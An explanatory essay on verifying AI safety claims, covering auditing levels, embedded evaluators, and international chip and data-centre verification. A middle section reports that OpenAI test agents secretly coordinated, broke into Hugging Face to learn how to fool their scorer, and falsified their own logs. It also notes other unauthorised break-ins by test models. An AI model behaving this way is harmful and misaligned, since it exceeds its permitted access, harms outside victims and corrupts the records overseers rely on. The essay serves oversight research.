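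A court is a sensible safeguard against officials who might block a model for political reasons or to favour a competitor. But the bill would place the whole burden of proof on the government, at a standard it could rarely meet. The government would have lost a case about Claude Opus 4, since a trial of written plans doesn't show that an attack is imminent. The word "imminent" suits a danger that officials can see approaching, but a model that can help make a weapon may sit harmlessly on a server for a year before someone with bad intentions asks it for that help.

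Dario Amodei's plan, published in November, would have the government act earlier. It includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks repeated his earlier accusation that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture. By early December neither the bill nor the plan had become law.

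Blocking a model's training is harder to justify with evidence than blocking its release, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Officials would have to rely on forecasts, tests of earlier models and the developer's plans. A strict standard of evidence would make the power to block training useless, and a loose one would let officials stop almost any project. The waiting period avoids this problem because it would apply when a model is much stronger than the last one, without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous. If the model turned out to be harmless, the developer would have lost two or three months.

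A law on releases could likewise tie the standard of proof to how long a restriction lasts. The government might win a 60-day pause by showing a court credible scientific evidence of a specific catastrophic danger, much as *Pfizer* requires. The developer would have to hand over its test results during the pause. The pause would end unless the government, once it had those results, could show that the danger was more likely than not. For a model that stays on the developer's own servers, even the first step may often be unnecessary, because officials can seek a restriction after release. The first step matters much more for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because no court can recall published weights.

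## Ways to verify a developer's claims

A government that makes developers hand over their test results still has to decide whether to believe them. Verification means checking a claim without having to trust whoever made it, so the claim must be specific enough to turn out false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) observes that AI companies often describe their safeguards too vaguely for anyone to verify. An auditor can't check a claim that a filter is "robust", but if the company says the filter stopped 98 of 100 attempts by hired attackers to get help with a virus, the auditor can repeat the attempts.

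### What auditors can see

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine developers' confidential information and publish their conclusions. What the auditors can verify depends on their access. If they can only send questions to a model, they learn only how it answers those questions. If they can also see its weights and internal activity, they can look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Training and testing logs let them check whether the developer ran the tests it described and reported the bad results. Interviews with staff let them find out whether employees follow the written safety rules.

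Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
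| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff | Careless practices; cherry-picked results | Secret training runs; long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety decisions | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring tools |
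| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Computing hardware as well, with unannounced inspections | Small secret training runs; hidden copies without safeguards | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

When Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, only the first level existed in practice. They recommended it for every frontier developer and said the leading ones should soon move to the second. They thought the top two levels might become feasible in 2027 if investment in the necessary tools began quickly.

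An audit at the first level can reduce the fear that a novice could get dangerous help from a product on sale. It does little to reduce the fear that the company is running a more dangerous model in-house, because the auditors may never hear of that model. To check for one, they need a full account of how the company uses its computers, in which a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap.

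An accurate audit of a single model can also miss important risks. A company may filter its public model carefully but give one large customer a version with weaker filters, or it may change a filter the week after the audit. It may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief can run the model without any filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company instead of one model.

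Even several million dollars a year is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Skilled people are scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people on this work. Several co-authors work for such organisations, which would benefit from much more auditing, so somebody else should check the cost estimates.

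### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, which they say became rubber-stamping. A fee that stays the same whatever the auditor finds doesn't remove the incentive, because the auditor still wants to be hired again.

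Other industries often doubt an auditor's independence if more than 10% or 15% of its fees come from one client. That rule would be hard to apply in frontier AI. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%, and only six companies signed the White House accord.

Somebody other than the developer could pay for audits, such as a regulator, an industry-wide fund or the developers' insurers. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want accurate audits. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion, and the larger disasters are the ones that worry governments most. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one arrangement because there is little evidence about how well each works.

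An evaluator who takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. This dependence was a difficulty in the best-known independent investigation so far, into the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had done so to get the solutions to their test, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the same motive. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Outsiders had little information with which to judge the announcement. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's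 president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

OpenAI then gave access to three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could examine in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had records of the actions and written reasoning of about 1,300 agents, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

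At first the investigators had only about 285 of the agents' records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators tested this set by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to its sender. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This kind of check is valuable because investigators don't have to take the company's word that it has given them nearly everything.

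OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, which was not the motive people had assumed. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task and looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right code for any task, but they believed that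 the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. Cotra says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the investigators discovered the falsification only on their second-to-last day. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, which would probably have been too short to find it.

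Before these findings, Cotra had expected a few agents that wanted the answer key. She says she was wrong about both their number and their goal. A developer can hide the answers better if agents only want answers, but if hundreds of agents cooperate to defeat whatever is judging them, it also has to change how it trains them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

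OpenAI later moved closer to the investigators' view. In August, its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that many agents kept attacking days after finding the right code, though it still called looking up solutions online a primary driver. The independent account was more alarming than OpenAI's first one, which weakens the idea that the company invented or inflated the event for publicity but doesn't show whether it welcomed the attention.

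Cotra went much further in her personal essay, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. That is her judgement, not a finding of the investigation, which had no way to measure how close the incident was to a takeover.

### What stayed unknown

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed to seven questions. The dates excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards from May and their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for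 similar cases. The investigators at OpenAI could do none of this with the main model.

The records were too long for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Hjalmar Wijk calling the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The team saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out. They also couldn't rule out cleverer falsification in the records, or explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

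METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models. Wijk and colleagues say they also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their choices in writing and editing it. They stand by their conclusions. A law requiring companies to give investigators access after a serious incident would remove much of this pressure.

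### Evaluators inside the company

An investigator who already works in the building may see trouble earlier than one who arrives after an incident and has to reconstruct what happened. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require certain narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content.

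Some evaluators need the developer's approval to publish their findings, including SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a government sends bank examiners, and the bank can't choose them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* notes that METR takes no money from AI companies, but that some critics see a conflict of interest in private auditing and want state regulation instead. Six evaluators are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size, so they can examine only the dangers they have time for.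 They may also gradually adopt the views of their colleagues at the company.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much a reviewer's access matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal version of the report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They could judge whether the argument made sense, but not whether the evidence behind it was complete.

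A separate METR team had extensive internal data when it reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But the reviewers also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, a finding that a company has little incentive to announce itself.

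In the same project, METR also made a more cautious estimate than Anthropic's staff had. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### Checking claims without publishing secrets

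Readers can't check that estimate themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster.

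That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from everyone else. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a shortened report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second team of reviewers could also read the full version and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The public would still have to trust the people who had seen the evidence, but there would be more of them, and the company wouldn't have chosen them all.

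Evaluators and developers can reveal less to each other if the tests run in a sealed computing environment, where the evaluators can't copy the model and the developer can't see their questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Developers can also commit to a test plan and pass mark before testing by publishing a hash of the document that contains them, as Anthropic did for its hidden software flaws. When the developer later releases the document, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the pass mark hasn't changed. The document also needs some random text. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed the wording could try every pass mark from 1 to 100 until the hash matched, and learn the pass mark early.

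A matching hash doesn't show that the test was any good. A company could also publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that made it look best. To prevent this, the company should say at the start how many plans there are and when it will reveal them all.

### Checks during development and public tests

Companies usually do their most thorough testing when a model is nearly finished. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) compares this to a chip factory that tests only at the end of the production line, and so learns that a chip has failed but not which step went wrong. Chipmakers measure at each step, so they can find the fault while there is still time to act. Taylor set up the US government's centre for testing AI, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and says it made a mistake by not placing teams inside the laboratories.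 It lacked the money and access to do so. He now runs a company that develops AI meant to produce trustworthy results, so he has a commercial interest in verification.

OpenAI's account of the break-in supports his case. The company found afterwards that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. Evaluators tracking those rates in May or June might have raised the alarm before the attack. However, if the developer trains the model to pass such checks, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.

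Taylor also wants the government to publish a set of tests alongside its classified ones, starting with defence against biological threats, child safety and ways to trace AI-generated material. Agencies could then refuse to buy a system without results from these tests. Anyone could rerun a public test on a model that is on sale, so a company that misreported its score would risk exposure. Outsiders also bring expertise that a small team lacks. Bruce Schneier and David Lie, on Schneier on Security, argue for giving funded access to academics and to specialists in fields such as medical devices, where a general AI evaluator may not know what to look for.

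Developers and attackers can prepare for a test they have read. Taylor responds to this objection that cryptographers settled the issue long ago, since the methods that protect government secrets are public and people trust them for that reason. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a cipher with a public method still has a secret key to keep it secure. If a test's questions are public, a developer can train a model to do well on those questions alone.

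Models can exploit published tests too. After the ExploitGym agents reached the internet, some read the test's paper and public code, which made the right answers easy to work out. According to Wijk and colleagues, those answers would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the second check that the agents thought it might run.

The government could publish its test method and keep the current questions secret, much as cryptographers publish an algorithm and keep the key secret. It could replace the questions regularly and release the old ones, except for some questions about weapons, which should never become public. If a model scored 95% on the old questions and 60% on equally hard new ones, testers would have good reason to suspect that it had been trained on the old set. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to keep or train on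 an evaluator's questions. Evaluators can add distinctive text to the questions and later check whether a model has learned it. None of these measures helps if a model recognises that it is being tested.

### Monitoring after release

Developers change their products constantly, so an audit can be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that state the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and its filters, and that lapse when those conditions change. Outsiders can detect that a developer has changed something by regularly sending a model the same questions and comparing the patterns in its answers, but this doesn't show whether the change is dangerous.

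Monitoring real use can catch failures too rare to appear in tests, if the people who see them recognise what they are seeing. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' use of the board was. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

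Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found that its models had broken into three companies' systems. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company had missed some sessions that included a fourth incident, from January. It disclosed that incident in September. If each of the first three break-ins happened in a single session, an auditor who sampled 1,000 sessions at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Auditors therefore need to search all the records for warning signs as well as read a sample.

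Incident reports include only what companies disclose. OpenAI didn't disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it. A legal duty to report, like California's, helps with incidents that a company knows about and recognises as serious. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't monitor the copies that other people run. For incidents that companies miss or don't recognise as serious, governments depend on victims, journalists and employees. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels and even rewards for whistleblowers.

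### Why nobody can check safety like a proof

People can verify some AI outputs without an auditor. Taylor gives the example of an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that a computer can check. Anyone can download these proofs and verify them in minutes.

Readers can verify a formal proof without trusting its author, who need not even be human. The author states the theorem in a precise formal language and writes out every step of the proof. A program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. Readers have to trust only the checker, which many people can inspect, but they must also make sure that the formal statement means what the author says it means, because the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

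A comparable statement about a model might be that its output is never harmful, whatever the input. The model is fairly easy to describe formally, since it is a fixed file of numbers with exact rules for using them. Harm is harder to define because it depends on who reads the output. The same paragraph about growing bacteria may help a student with homework or give an attacker the missing step. A formal definition of harm would need a mathematical description of who might read the output, what they already know and what they would do next.

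Agents make verification harder because they act on other systems. A rule that they must never enter a computer without permission requires a description of every computer they could reach and who may use it. The agents at OpenAI used previously unknown software flaws, which a description written beforehand would probably have left out.

Even a simple definition leaves an enormous amount to prove. Suppose a developer claims only that a model will never output one particular password. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs that are 1,000 tokens long. Nobody can try them all, so a proof would have to cover every input at once, and researchers don't understand the numbers inside a large model well enough to construct one.

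Engineers can prove narrower claims about the ordinary software around a model. They might prove that a program between an agent and the internet rejects every request that isn't on an approved list. That would address one worst case without anyone having to understand the agent. But the proof would hold only if the hardware worked as described and the agent had no other way to reach the internet.

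## Ways to verify what rival countries are doing

A government that can check its own AI companies may still not know what a rival country is building. It may then assume the worst, that the rival is secretly racing ahead, and race in response. The rival can reason the same way. Uncertainty about rivals is the second source of worst-case reasoning, alongside uncertainty about the models, and it pushes towards less caution. In the earlier table of scores, adding a rival's possible lead switched the maximin choice from restricting a model to releasing it.

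### Why Trump rejected a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in AI development and wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". President Trump dismissed the idea the next day. He wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

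Amodei shares some of this fear. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so it can't overtake the US and its allies during a slowdown. With a large enough lead, American companies could slow down without knowing exactly what China was doing. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China has kept narrowing the gap despite the restrictions.

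In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observed that American and Chinese lawmakers both seemed to be backing away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. When one country does this, the other has more reason to do the same.

Better information about China wouldn't have answered all of Trump's objections. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he also called the companies' concerns "a hoax". A president who sees no danger has little reason to slow down, even if he can inspect every Chinese data centre. Verification matters most to a government that wants both sides to slow down but is afraid of doing so alone.

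### How sure a government has to be

Suppose such a government scores the possible results as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Rival slows down | Rival secretly races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slow down | 10 | −50 |
| Race | 5 | 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival really slows down. Slowing down is worth 10*q* − 50(1 − *q*), and racing is worth 5*q*. Slowing down is better only if 55*q* > 50, so *q* must be above about 91%. If a government is 60% sure that its rival will slow down, it will race, although it would prefer that neither side did.

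The threshold depends heavily on how bad the government thinks it would be to fall behind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". If falling behind scores −5,000 instead of −50, the government has to be 99.9% sure that its rival is complying, and no inspection system is likely to make it that sure.

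Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder problem among AI companies, and governments may have it too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other has stopped. The table would show a prisoner's dilemma if racing against a rival that slows down scored 20 instead of 5. Verification can still help, because a country that expects to be caught racing must also expect its rival to start racing again.

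### The missile gap

The United States made an error of this kind during the Cold War. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and in 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that it was mass-producing ICBMs.

American intelligence agencies knew a good deal about the Soviet missile. Kent (1961), in *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a draft briefing for the director of the CIA, was confident that the agencies had detected virtually all successful launches. But they didn't know how many missiles the Soviet Union had ready to fire. Foreigners could not travel in most of the country, and U-2 spy planes had photographed the test sites but few of the places where the missiles might be.

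*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records what each agency had estimated in 1960. The table compares those figures with later estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union could have ready on launchers.

| Estimate | For 1961 | For 1963 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
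| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later joint estimate, for October 1963 | | 105–120 |

The 1960 figures were all too high. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird that the CIA published, finds that they rested on little more than some test flights and rough guesses about how many missiles Soviet factories could make.

Several groups gained from the high missile estimates. The Air Force, which had the highest estimate, stood to get more money if the Soviet Union had more missiles. Opposition politicians used leaked estimates to attack President Eisenhower, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap. Khrushchev gained too, because the estimates made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Soviet secrecy left all the agencies guessing, and the Army and Navy also guessed too high.

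Satellites supplied most of the missing evidence. The first fully successful satellite mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over the country. In the spring of 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September US intelligence agencies cut their joint estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers. The missile gap favoured the United States, and according to Bird and Bird it probably had since 1959.

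The analysts made their estimate without waiting for proof that there were no hidden missiles. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which reprints the September estimate, shows that they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They set the top of their range high enough to allow for a few missed sites, but the Air Force still disagreed.

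The new evidence also confirmed a real danger. The Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. The evidence could not show what Soviet leaders would decide next, so the analysts declined to give numbers for any date after mid-1963. Their forecast for mid-1963 held up well, since a later estimate in the State Department's records, for a date about three months afterwards, falls within their range.

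The false alarm was expensive. Bird and Bird report that the missile test and Sputnik led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Satellites can photograph missile sites but not a model's weights, which fit on storage devices that a person can carry. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one running a model that answers questions about recipes. Amodei has suggested a speed limit on AI that improves itself, based on Cold War missile treaties. Nobody can measure the speed of self-improvement from outside a company, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was uncertain even with inside access.

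Diplomats have dealt with this kind of problem before by leaving activities they couldn't check out of the agreement. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but allowed tests underground.

The nearest equivalent for AI is to regulate large collections of chips. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of them, in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Baker and colleagues therefore focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Rules at that scale would miss small experiments and new ideas that reduce the computing power needed for training, so the scale that matters may shrink over time.

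Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that countries used their declared chips as they said, and that nobody is running a large project on undeclared chips. The second job requires proving a negative, as with the missiles.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Governments could begin by tracking chips from the factory to the data centre. If a country bought 500,000 chips and declared only 400,000, inspectors would ask about the other 100,000. Sales records and satellite images of large data centres already exist, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. A country could evade tracking by smuggling chips, making its own, spreading them over many small sites, or renting them abroad. NDTV describes Chinese use of American chips in Southeast Asian data centres as a harder loophole to close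 than the copying of American models.

Inspectors can check whether a known data centre's declared work accounts for all the computing it did. Power meters and other sensors can help estimate the total. Suppose a site runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. If the estimate could be off by 5%, the site could hide 450,000 chip-days, the equivalent of 5,000 chips running the whole time. That is enough for a project of the size Baker and colleagues want to catch, so the sensors have to be quite precise.

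Countries could add such sensors to existing sites, but somebody still has to build them, protect them from tampering and work out how much power a given task should use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort.

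### Checking what a computation was

Inspectors who know that a site was busy also need to know what it was doing. A developer could save records of a training run at many stages. Inspectors would then pick some stages at random, repeat the work on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the results match the records. If 1% of the stages are false, repeating 300 randomly chosen stages gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one false one.

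Repeating selected stages to check a developer's records works only if the developer commits to those records before it knows which stages the inspectors will choose. Even if the developer is honest, the repeated stages may give slightly different results. A dishonest developer could also design data and code to pass the check. Baker and colleagues list tests for such fakes among the unsolved research problems.

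Devices attached to chips could also copy the data passing between them and compare it with the declared work. These devices could be added to existing chips, though the strongest versions would require redesigning the surrounding equipment. Alternatively, chips could record their own activity. Some already have related security features, and this method could eventually reveal the most about how chips were used. But a country would worry that a foreign manufacturer had built in a secret weakness, and it might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

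Governments and companies will resist verification if inspectors can steal their models. amodo suggests in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while the weights, customer data and training data stay secret. Chinese researchers are interested in similar tools. Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

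Even perfect records would not show that a model is safe, because the agreed tests might have missed a danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that working out which technical rules reduce the danger is a separate problem.

### Staff and spies

Large AI projects employ many people, and any of them could reveal a violation. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. With only 20 people, it is about 18%. A government could evade detection by keeping the group small and loyal, or by frightening everyone in it. If everyone is frightened, their decisions are also far from independent.

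Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are simple enough to set up now, with confidential channels and protection from the whistleblower's own government. That protection would be hard to guarantee; the Soviet Union, for example, executed Oleg Penkovskiy in 1963 for passing secrets to Britain and the United States.

An agreement could also let inspectors interview engineers privately and compare their answers. Inspectors have used interviews in other fields, so this too could start soon. But engineers can rehearse a story or lie convincingly.

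Intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking, as they already do, to look for hidden projects without the rival's permission. But other countries can't easily check secret evidence, and a rival may see an attempt to inspect its computers as an attempt to steal its models. Secrecy and deception can also mislead the agencies, as Khrushchev's boasts did.

### Combining imperfect checks

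Verification methods that are each far from perfect can be enough in combination. The government that was 60% sure its rival was honest needed to be 91% sure. Of 100 such rivals, 60 would be honest and 40 would cheat. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a cheat, only 5 of the 40 would escape all three. Of the 65 rivals with a clean record, 60 would be honest, so the government could be about 92% sure of a rival with no detected cheating, just above the level it needed.

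Real checks can fail for the same reason, so the true figure would be lower. For example, a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably coach people for interviews too. Hardware checks are worth adding because they fail for different reasons. Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. They also think countries could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers improve them.

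Verification can expose secrets, and a device that can switch off a rival's chips gives enormous power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown.

### What governments and researchers are doing

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signers included chief executives and chief scientists. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that the signers wanted to prepare for a slowdown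 that might be needed later, not to start one immediately.

That request is easier to justify than a slowdown, because research on verification costs relatively little and keeps the option open. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want verification tools developed faster, even though they aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. With colleagues at the Institute for Progress, they also recommend that the US use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

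Researchers from the United States and China have begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into claims that each can check. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

A comprehensive treaty still looks unlikely. Bremmer, at GZERO Media, sees little room for a deal while both governments focus on winning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a flexible set of arrangements, including technical exchanges between experts, to take at least one or two years of work. It notes that China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, so American testers may not know whose word to rely on.

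Any agreement reached in the next year or two would probably come before most hardware checks are ready. It would have to begin with shared tests, incident reports, interviews and whistleblower protection, and leave room to add hardware checks later.
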